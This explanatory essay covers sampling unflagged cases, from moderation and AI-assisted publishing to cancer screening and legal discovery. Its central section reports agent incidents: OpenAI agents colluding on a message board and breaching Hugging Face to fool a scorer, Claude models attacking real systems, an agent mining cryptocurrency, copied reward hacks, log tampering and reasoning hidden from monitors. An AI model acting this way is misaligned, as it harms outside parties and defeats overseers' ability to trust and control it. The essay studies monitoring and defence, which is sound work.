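Harmful posts receive 1.09 million of the 1.1 billion views, or 0.1%. The platform could truthfully report that figure while 9,901 harmful posts, about 1% of all posts, remained online.

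A random sample of 10,000 views would include about ten harmful ones, with a 95% confidence interval for the rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The platform could also use this sample to estimate the number of harmful posts, by giving more weight to views of posts that few people saw. Each sampled view represents about 110,000 views, so a sampled view of a post with only 100 views represents about 1,100 such posts. On average, nine of the ten harmful views would be of these little-seen posts, giving an estimate of about 9,900 harmful posts. The estimate would still leave out posts with no views, and private messages if the platform sampled only public posts.

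Even a low rate of harmful posts can also mean frequent exposure for an individual. Someone who sees 300 posts a day, each with a 0.1% chance of being harmful, has an 88% chance of seeing at least one harmful post in a week. Real exposure is less even because people's recommendations and contacts differ. In 2023, Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, told US senators that about one in eight Instagram users aged 13 to 15 in an internal survey reported receiving unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Many such approaches arrive in private messages, so surveys can reveal harm that a sample of public posts would miss.

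### The case for reviewing by reach

The hypothetical platform also shows why it makes sense for moderators to start with popular posts. A little-seen post is 100 times as likely to be harmful as a popular one, but a popular post has 1,000 times as many views. A popular post therefore accounts for an average of 10 harmful views, compared with 1 for a little-seen post. If each check takes the same time, moderators who start with popular posts cover ten times as many harmful views per hour.

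That figure overstates the benefit slightly, because removing a post doesn't undo the views it already had. If a moderator checks a post at 10,000 views and it would otherwise have reached 100,000, removing it then can prevent 90% of its views. A lower threshold would prevent more views but require more checks, and platforms with hundreds of millions of posts can't check them all by hand.

The calculation also treats every view as equally harmful, though a death threat read only by its target can do more harm than an insult that thousands of people scroll past. Meta sensibly ranks posts by severity as well as reach, but this works only for posts whose severity the software can recognise. Reviewing a small random sample of little-seen posts could uncover harm that the software doesn't recognise.

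### Choosing text by how well it performs

Companies can also use popularity to decide what an AI system learns to write. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with simulated customers, voters and social media users. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

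For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions of a message. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies, who each commented on both versions and picked one. The researchers trained the model on the version that most of the simulated people preferred and discarded the other. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresentation, disinformation and other faults.

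The table shows the results for the second method. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against the original exceeded 50%.

| Task and fault | Model | Gain, in percentage points | Faulty messages before | Faulty messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
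| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Although the models had instructions to stay truthful, disinformation nearly tripled in Qwen's social media posts, while it fell in Llama's. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and found increases in nine of the ten combinations of model and fault.

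The paper's summary makes the trade-off in sales look steeper than it was, because it pairs a 6.3-point gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing that came from a different training method. The method that produced the 6.3-point gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%. With Qwen, the same method raised misrepresentation from 0.91% to 1.43% while hardly improving sales. That is an increase from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, so it could easily be due to chance. If the increase is real, a model can become less accurate without becoming more persuasive.

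The automated fault checker also adds uncertainty. It agreed with human judgments on 88 of 100 examples, but only about ten examples per fault were clean. That is far too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 1% or 2%, which would be as large as several of the rates in the table. A constant false alarm rate would not by itself explain the increases, but a change in writing style might trigger more false alarms.

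The results also depended on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income. Misrepresentation and populism again rose, by averages of 18% and 19% respectively, relative to the original models. Disinformation in election messages did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%.

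Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This is good evidence that the gain in persuasiveness was not just a quirk of GPT-4o-mini. However, the participants didn't buy or receive anything, so they had no chance to be disappointed. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. A shop that counted returns as well as sales might train its model to be more accurate.

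Someone who read only the winning messages could easily miss the change, because even after training, the checker detected no disinformation in about 95% of Qwen's social media posts. Some of the faults were also small, such as a post about a bombing that gave the death toll as 80 when the article had reported at least 78. A reader would need the original article to notice the difference.

### Who finds the errors in AI-assisted publishing

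In late 2022 CNET, a US technology news site, began publishing personal finance articles that an AI tool had drafted and its editors had checked. In January 2023 another site, Futurism, pointed out serious mistakes. One article said that $10,000 in savings at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in a year, instead of $300. CNET then reviewed all 77 of its AI-assisted articles and corrected 41 of them.

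Reviewing every article gave a much better estimate of the error rate than counting complaints would have. The 53% figure includes minor faults such as incomplete company names, and without a similar review of human-written articles, it can't show how many errors the AI tool added. Editors had read and approved all 77 articles, but they may have trusted the drafts too much or found mistakes hard to spot in fluent prose.

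In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. A freelance writer had used AI to prepare it for a company that supplied material to newspapers. The *Sun-Times* had not checked the list because it assumed the supplier had. Readers noticed and complained on social media.

Later that year *Wired* and *Business Insider* removed articles by "Margaux Blanchard", apparently an invented freelance writer whose work came from AI. An editor at another magazine had become suspicious of one of her pitches. *Business Insider* then searched its archive and removed about 40 essays with suspect bylines, according to *The Washington Post*. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article after Scott Shambaugh, a software developer, pointed out that he had never said the words it attributed to him, which an AI tool had made up.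 Ars Technica reviewed its recent work and reported no further cases.

Outsiders found the first error in all four cases. Relying on them has the same weakness as reviewing by popularity, because an article with few readers has few people who might complain. If each reader has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing an error and reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9999^(number of readers)

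If each reader independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting an error, the chance of at least one complaint is 99% for an article with 50,000 readers and 10% for one with 1,000. Combining complaints with a popularity threshold therefore adds little protection against errors in articles that few people read.

Academic papers show the same difficulty, because most readers don't look up every reference. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-generated text, reported checking 4,841 papers accepted for the 2025 NeurIPS conference. It found at least 100 invented references in about 50 papers, roughly 1% of the total. Peer reviewers had approved all of these papers. A false reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's research, as the conference's organisers replied, but it does show that nobody checked that part of the paper carefully. GPTZero checked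 only accepted papers, so its figure does not show whether the rejected ones had more.

The organisers of ICLR checked papers submitted for 2026 for invented references before acceptance. *Science at LLM Speed* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes how software flagged suspicious references, which senior reviewers and then the conference's leaders checked. At least three people reviewed every confirmed case, and the conference rejected every paper that had one. Some of the flagged references were real, including works with translated titles.

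Those human checks protected authors from false accusations, but they covered only the references that the software had flagged.

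## Incident reports of side effects outside the score

Content platforms at least try to measure harm, whereas AI developers usually score an agent's run only by whether it completed the task. Incidents that some developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026 show what else agents can do along the way. Most happened during cybersecurity tests, in which a company asks a model to break into practice targets to find out how dangerous the model could be.

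### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must write a working attack. To prove it succeeded, the agent submits a secret string from the target, and an automated scorer checks the string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access.

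OpenAI later let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had contacted one another through a shared internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

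The attack did not improve the agents' scores, according to OpenAI's description of it in iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct string for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the string. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's report puts more weight on an attempt to steal solutions.

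A reviewer who opened only successful runs would have missed most of the relevant ones. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, so the reviewer would have opened no runs on them. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

Some of the successes may have been false too. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks, or at least 269, cannot be solved in the intended way. If that is right, models must have passed at least 71 of them by some other route. The estimate could also be too high.

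In training, harmful behaviour sometimes raised the score. After the attack, OpenAI searched old traces and found that agents had probed and exploited the systems around them increasingly often during one training run. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it obtained the original and copied it. Someone who checked only the finished program would have seen an excellent copy. The agent received a positive reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

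### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI's staff and monitors noticed something wrong several times before they understood what had happened.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not know about the board or grasp its importance |
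| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the crash of the shared service, which agents had overloaded | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

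OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, nine days after they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers and ten weeks after an agent had left the first message for others. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a monitoring system had detected the intrusion earlier that week by linking several security signals. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that its agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them.

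There may have been more signs of trouble in May. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that agents hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site that month. OpenAI acknowledges that agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, but says it has no evidence linking this to the July attack.

Some employees had also complained. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a summary from *The New York Times*, which had seen emails in which two employees told executives that OpenAI was not monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly, and the employees said no new protocols followed. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered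 telling OpenAI, and none did.

OpenAI therefore had alarms that did not depend on the score, and people responded to them. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The mistake on 27 June is easier to understand because a network scan looks fairly normal in a test of hacking ability.

### Anthropic's four incidents

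OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. A fourth emerged in August.

In all four cases, the task was to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in tests built by an outside partner had left the connection open.

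| Model | Runs | What it did outside the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and continued after recognising that it was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database |
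| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real |

These incidents went unnoticed for much longer than the attack on Hugging Face. The earliest of the first three dated from April, about three months before the review. The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially managed to reach had not detected anything. The package repository's automatic system removed the malicious package after about an hour, but the removal did not alert Anthropic to what its model had done.

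The fourth incident happened in January, and the first search missed it. Anthropic found it about seven months later while gathering traces for METR. In its September assessment, Anthropic describes a much wider search of about 481 million traces. A first filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

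In July, Anthropic thought that Claude had attacked real systems largely because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the trace, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and biased reasoning about the evidence. Even people who read a full trace can be misled if they take the model's stated reasons at face value.

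### The firewall alerts about ROME

Training can produce side effects unrelated to the task. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the development of ROME, an agent trained largely on programming tasks with automatic tests. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the team's training servers for trying to reach internal systems and producing traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team writes that this first signal came from security records and "not from training curves".

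The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred across several runs, and when the team checked its training traces, the alert times consistently matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. None of this was requested or needed to complete the tasks. The account gives no dates, so we know that the delay lasted several runs but not how many days.

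The matching times and logged commands are good evidence that the agent was responsible, but they don't show why it did these things. The team blames reinforcement learning. However, mining cryptocurrency would not help an agent pass a programming test, so it is not obvious how rewarding a high score could have led to it.

### How one accepted cheat spreads

A false success can also change what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with tests or write code for specific test inputs, and told them to report a task they could not complete. Agents could pass only by cheating, for example by returning the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

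Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions. Software labelled these as accepted if they passed the tests. After seeing a cheating submission that had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

That comparison could exaggerate the effect. If some problems were easier to cheat on, they would have produced both more accepted cheats and more cheating afterwards. Vaid avoided this in other experiments by controlling what each agent saw.

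| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | Cheated with one in view |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

The effect is still large, but it depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Someone reviewing successes would see the accepted cheat and might well recognise it, but other agents could have copied it by then. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw one of those cheats also cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting the cheat from the shared record would work better.

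Warnings worked much better before a cheat was marked as accepted than after. When an honest teammate posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it had been marked as accepted.

Cheating also spread when no label marked the work as accepted. Vaid planted one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where agents could see the work of six neighbours. The share that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to 12% instead. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated.

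The faulty tests gave agents an unusually strong reason to copy, because honest work could not pass. Cheating would probably spread less in ordinary programming, where honest work usually can pass. But impossible tasks also occur by accident, as they did in ExploitGym.

### What disclosed incidents can and cannot show

The public learns of an incident only if someone notices it and a company discloses it. Side effects that crash a service or set off a firewall are more likely to be noticed than quiet ones, such as an agent reading a file it should not have opened, so disclosed cases are a poor guide to how often side effects occur.

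Anthropic's first search comes closest to giving a rate because it covered a defined set of runs, finding 6 harmful ones among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. That is a minimum, since the search could have missed others, and it applies only to one company's cybersecurity tests, most of which were probably sealed properly. Random sampling would have been a poor way to find such rare events. A sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and a 95% chance would have required a sample of about 55,000.

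The share was much higher at OpenAI. If it launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board were up to 6% of them. But those agents faced many impossible tasks and ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. In a later test, OpenAI found that models compromised systems less than a hundredth as often when given the instructions and software its products use.

Wijk and colleagues also had to leave most of the reading to AI. During their six days on OpenAI's premises, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI limited the investigation mainly to the week of 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the training incidents in May or how staff had responded to alerts. OpenAI's own report also leaves out the exact instructions the company gave the agents (Forlini,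 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

### Was poor isolation the real cause?

Poor isolation explains most of the harm to outsiders. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. OpenAI's agents could not have attacked Hugging Face without a way onto the internet. Reading only successful outputs is a much weaker explanation, and neither company relied on that alone. OpenAI had security monitors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time and generally ran automated reviews on a sample of traces from the others. These incidents therefore do not show that reading only successes causes harmful behaviour.

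A gap in isolation stays open until someone notices it, so poor isolation does not explain why the problems lasted so long. Anthropic's January incident involved the same partner and kind of misconfiguration as the three later ones. If someone had read the January trace promptly, Anthropic would probably have checked the partner's other tests before April. OpenAI had a similar opportunity in May, when a team saw an agent on the internet without permission.

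Some agents also need internet access to do their work. In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Better isolation is still the most effective single measure for tests that can run without a connection. For agents that send emails, buy things or change live systems, a company has to rely more on limits and monitoring.

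Removing impossible tasks would help too. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every exercise has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when the intended one is blocked.

### Monitoring that ignores the score

The automatic alerts that exposed ROME's activity and the attack on Hugging Face came from records of network traffic, account activity and crashed services. Companies can collect these records for every run, whatever its score, without having a person read the output.

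Network monitoring is simplest in an environment that should be sealed, because any outside connection is a fault. Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an alert at the first connection could have stopped them long before they finished. Traffic to services that agents are allowed to use is harder to judge. For example, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a service they needed to install software.

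Spending limits can restrict how much an agent does before anyone notices. ROME's agent diverted processors from training to mining, which raised costs. At OpenAI, agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed more reasoning. But a limit has to be able to stop the run, and Knight Capital's could not.

Changes to shared systems also leave clear signs. On 26 June, agents created two administrator accounts on OpenAI's shared service, and responders discovered on 5 July that agents had control of it. An alert for every new administrator account could have cut those nine days to minutes.

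All such monitors produce false alarms. If one had caught all six harmful runs in Anthropic's first search and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, people would have received about 1,410 false alerts, or 235 for each real one. With real alerts this rare, the prevalence effect could lead people to dismiss them. In its checks of training tasks, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives.

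In response, OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity by default if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. This rule would have suited the scan on 27 June, but it will also let false alarms interrupt legitimate work.

Monitors can also read an agent's written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate with hindsight, having expanded the system after studying the attack. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its own incidents, and they missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. A network monitor would have recorded the connection regardless of what the model wrote.

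Companies should keep these records where agents cannot change them. Wijk and colleagues studied roughly 1,300 traces and found that agents had altered parts of at least 96, apparently as small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

Including the alerts in the training score can backfire. Vaid cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which agents trained to avoid a monitor's penalties kept cheating but stopped revealing their intentions in their reasoning. Anthropic says it modified its training monitor to avoid encouraging evasion. OpenAI plans to use automated judges that discourage unsafe behaviour during training. To tell whether the behaviour has stopped or only become harder to see, it will also need monitors whose alerts never affect the reward.

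## What turned up when unflagged cases were checked

Finding out how many good results an evaluator has discarded requires examining cases it did not flag. Network monitors can expose a harmful run, but they can't provide this count. Cancer researchers, lawyers, tax authorities and particle physicists have all examined unflagged cases.

### Prostate cancer in men with normal test results

The PSA test measures a protein in the blood that tends to rise when a man has prostate cancer. Around 2000, doctors usually recommended a biopsy, which removes small samples of tissue with a needle, only if the reading was above about 4 nanograms per millilitre or the prostate felt abnormal. They therefore learned little about cancer in men with lower readings.

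In an American trial of a drug to prevent prostate cancer, doctors recommended a biopsy after seven years to every man without a cancer diagnosis, including those whose screening tests had flagged nothing. In 2004 Ian Thompson and colleagues reported on 2,950 men who had taken a placebo and never had a PSA above 4.0 or an abnormal examination. Biopsies found cancer in 449 of them, or 15.2%. Of those cancers, 67 had a Gleason score of 7 or more, meaning the cells looked abnormal enough to suggest a higher risk of spreading. *Does It Make Sense to Perform Prostate Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Men*, a 2026 paper, restates the rates for each PSA range.

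| Last PSA reading | Men with any cancer | Men with a Gleason score of 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 6.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| 1.1 to 2.0 | 17.0% | 2.0% |
| 2.1 to 3.0 | 23.9% | 4.6% |
| 3.1 to 4.0 | 26.9% | 6.7% |

Even in this trial, only 65% of 8,575 men in the placebo group had at least one biopsy, according to a later analysis, *Operating characteristics of prostate specific antigen in men with an initial PSA*. If men with a higher risk of cancer were more willing to have a biopsy, the 15% figure is too high. A needle can also miss a small tumour, which would make the figure too low.

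A year before Thompson's results, Rinaa Punglia and colleagues had estimated the missed cancers statistically. They used data from 6,691 men in a St Louis screening study, only 705 of whom had biopsies (Karr, 2003, *Lowdown on PSA levels*). From those 705, they modelled how the chance of cancer varied with age, PSA, examination results, race and family history, then applied the model to the other men. *PCA3 Testing for the Diagnosis and Management of Prostate Cancer* (Bradley, Palomaki and Gutman, 2013) gives the effect of this correction for verification bias in men under 60, at a PSA cutoff of 4.1.

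| | Biopsied men only | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 43% | 18% |
| False positive rate | 22% | 2% |

After correction, the test's estimated rate of missed cancers is much higher and its estimated rate of false alarms is much lower. Its estimated overall ability to separate men with cancer from men without it also improves, but this result is less certain. Bradley and colleagues describe a later study in which the correction hardly changed this ability, though 64% of the men in that study had biopsies, whereas Punglia's team had to rely on a model for nearly nine men in ten.

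### When a missed case does no harm

Punglia's team suggested lowering the cutoff to 2.6. Karr quotes a reply from Fritz Schröder and Ries Kranse, who ran a very large screening trial, warning that a lower cutoff would increase overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused trouble) and could lead to unnecessary treatment. H. B. Carter responded similarly to Thompson's results. According to Zepf's summary in *Tips from Other Journals*, Carter argued that autopsies had already shown prostate cancer to be common, and that cancers in men with low PSA are less likely to matter. NIH, the US government's medical research agency, expected about 230,000 American men to be diagnosed with prostate cancer in 2004 and about 30,000 to die of it.

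Some of the cancers in men with low PSA do matter. Ola, Talala and colleagues (2022), in *Prostate cancer incidence in men with prostate‐specific antigen below 3 ng/mL*, followed 20,268 Finnish men whose first PSA reading was below 3 ng/mL. Over a median of 17.6 years, doctors diagnosed prostate cancer in 1,840 of them, and 973 of those cancers had a Gleason score of 7 or more. Many probably began after the first test, so not all were misses. Carter had also argued that nobody had shown that screening saves lives. Ola and colleagues cite a European trial that has since found 20% fewer deaths from prostate cancer after 16 years, or one death avoided for every 570 men invited for screening.

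Estimates of the test's sensitivity depend heavily on what counts as a miss. Ola and colleagues cite a figure of about 24% when researchers compare the test with biopsy results, which include harmless cancers. The figure is over 87% when they compare later diagnoses in men who tested negative with those in an unscreened group. A team that samples its discarded outputs must also decide what counts as a miss, and should record both the number of missed outputs and what each would have been worth.

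### Lawyers who thought they had found 75%

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested a keyword search system on just under 40,000 documents from a corporate lawsuit. Two defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned these into searches and returned the results. The lawyers could ask for as many further searches as they liked. Searching for a request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that they were satisfied, meaning they believed they had more than 75% of the relevant documents.

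On the 40 requests that Blair and Maron measured, the searches had found an average of 20% of the relevant documents. Of the documents the searches did retrieve, 79% were relevant, so the lawyers had little reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

To estimate what was missing, Blair and Maron drew random samples from parts of the rest of the collection that seemed likely to contain relevant documents. The lawyers judged these without knowing whether a document came from a sample or from their own search. Sampling the whole collection would have required much more reading, because fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant to most requests. But Blair and Maron could not count relevant documents in the parts they left out, so the true share found was probably below 20%.

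The searches failed because people describe the same thing in different ways. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but many documents called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty". People who might have been to blame tended to use the vaguest words, so a search for "accident" could easily miss the documents that mattered most. In another case, the researchers traced one device through five names and stopped after 40 hours only because they ran out of time. The study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

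Grossman and Cormack (2020) write in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* that nobody had contradicted Blair and Maron's result in 35 years, and that people often mistake high precision for high sensitivity. Blair and Maron looked for signs of this mistake. Precision was 85% on requests where the lawyers accepted the first set of documents, slightly above the overall average, but the difference could have been due to chance. In tests run by a US government institute, keyword searches found an average of 57% of relevant documents in 2006, 22% in 2007 and 24% in 2008. Grossman and Cormack report much better results from some machine-learning tools, including a method whose name they have trademarked.

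### The elusion test, step by step

In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents, and the other side can't see what the search left behind. An elusion test estimates this from a random sample of the discarded documents. Favro, in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a 2023 order in a patent dispute, describes one from start to finish:

1. Deal Genius ran the agreed search terms on its employees' emails, read the matches and handed over 54 relevant documents.
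2. It put everything else, 590,706 documents, in the discard pile. This included both documents that matched no search term and documents that its reviewers had read and rejected.
3. It read a random sample of 2,397 documents from the pile.
4. Two were relevant, so the elusion rate was 2 ÷ 2,397, or 0.08%.
5. Multiplying that rate by the size of the pile gives about 490 missed documents. With only two finds to go on, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60 to 1,780.
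6. The two companies then discussed whether to search again.

O2COOL asked for one more search, which found 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro, whom the court had appointed to settle such disputes, took this as a reason to doubt the test. However, the sample contained only one in every 246 documents, so it had an 89% chance of missing all 28. The new search is therefore consistent with the estimate of 490. A random sample can show that documents are missing, but a better search can find them with much less work.

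Favro's stronger objection to relying on the 0.08% elusion rate was that Deal Genius had copied two employees' entire mailboxes, including many emails from outside the relevant years. Adding irrelevant documents lowers the elusion rate without recovering any relevant ones. In the example of 10,000 outputs, 60 of the 9,370 unflagged outputs are sound, so the elusion rate is only 0.64%, yet the evaluator has missed 30% of all sound outputs. A loop could halve the elusion rate by generating twice as many unsound outputs.

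Comparing the number missed with the number found is more useful. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, an article for specialists in legal document review, describes two hypothetical cases with 100,000 unread documents each. In both, reviewers find 5 relevant documents in a sample of 383, which implies that each case has between 400 and 3,000 relevant documents left.

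| Relevant documents already found | Estimated share of all relevant documents found |
|---|---|
| 30,000 | 91% to 99% |
| 4,000 | 57% to 91% |

Courts have treated this kind of check as reasonable even for simple keyword searches. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al.* (2018), a drug-pricing case that probably involved millions of documents, the defendants objected that sampling the documents the search had not returned would be expensive, but offered no evidence of the cost. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois sided with the plaintiffs, who wanted a sample large enough for a margin of error of 2% at 95% confidence.

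That margin, which requires a sample of about 2,400 documents, can mislead people. Grossman and Cormack explain that it means two percentage points of the whole pile, or 20,000 documents in a pile of a million. They suggest instead drawing 400 of the 2,400 from the documents selected for production, 400 from those that human reviewers rejected, and 1,600 from those that software rejected. An independent reviewer then reads all of them in random order without knowing which group each came from.

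The second group matters because people discard good documents too. Grossman and Cormack cite studies in which human reviewers found only 50% to 60% of the relevant documents on average. If software passes 70% of the relevant documents to a reviewer who recognises 70% of those, together they find 49%. A team that sampled only the outputs its evaluator rejected would not notice the relevant documents that the reviewer discarded.

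### Random tax audits and what they miss

Choosing cases at random removes selection bias, but a weak check can still miss problems in the cases chosen. The US Internal Revenue Service mostly audits tax returns that look suspicious, but it also audits some at random. The random audits can reveal unreported income in returns that didn't look suspicious, and they help the agency estimate how much evasion its targeted audits miss.

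In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) found that these random audits missed evasion through offshore accounts and pass-through businesses, whose profits are taxed as their owners' income. Other enforcement campaigns revealed the gap by exposing some of this evasion. An earlier version of the paper limits the finding to the audit methods of 2006 to 2013, so newer audits may detect more.

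In *Tax Evasion by the Wealthy*, a preliminary draft, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2020) described how random audits could make the very richest look unusually honest. In the audit data alone, the rate of evasion rose with income up to the 99th percentile and then dropped sharply. In a 2021 draft, Guyton and colleagues estimated that the top 1% failed to report more than 20% of their true income, including 6 percentage points that random audits had not detected. They suggested that sophisticated concealment has a fixed cost that is most worth paying for people with high incomes and a high chance of an audit.

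Anyone who samples discarded outputs can make similar errors. In the example, a random 5% of the unflagged outputs contains about 3 sound ones and 466 unsound ones. A reader who recognises only half of the sound outputs would estimate that the evaluator had missed 30, when it had missed 60. A reader who recognises all of them but also wrongly accepts 1% of the unsound ones would add nearly 5 false finds and estimate about 150. Because each find stands for 20 outputs, a second person should check every find before anyone estimates the total.

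### Collisions that physicists keep at random

At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, bunches of protons cross tens of millions of times a second inside each of the two largest detectors. That produces too much data to store, so fast electronics and software, together called the trigger, select at most a few thousand crossings a second for full recording. Physicists can't recover the discarded collisions, whereas a software team can rerun a discarded code change.

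Physicists record a small share of beam crossings at random, regardless of what the detector registered, then apply the trigger's rules to this sample to see what it would have kept. They also set looser rules and record a fixed fraction of the crossings that pass, such as one in 1,000, so that each one represents a known number of others. With two triggers for different particles, they can count how often one trigger worked among the crossings recorded because of the other.

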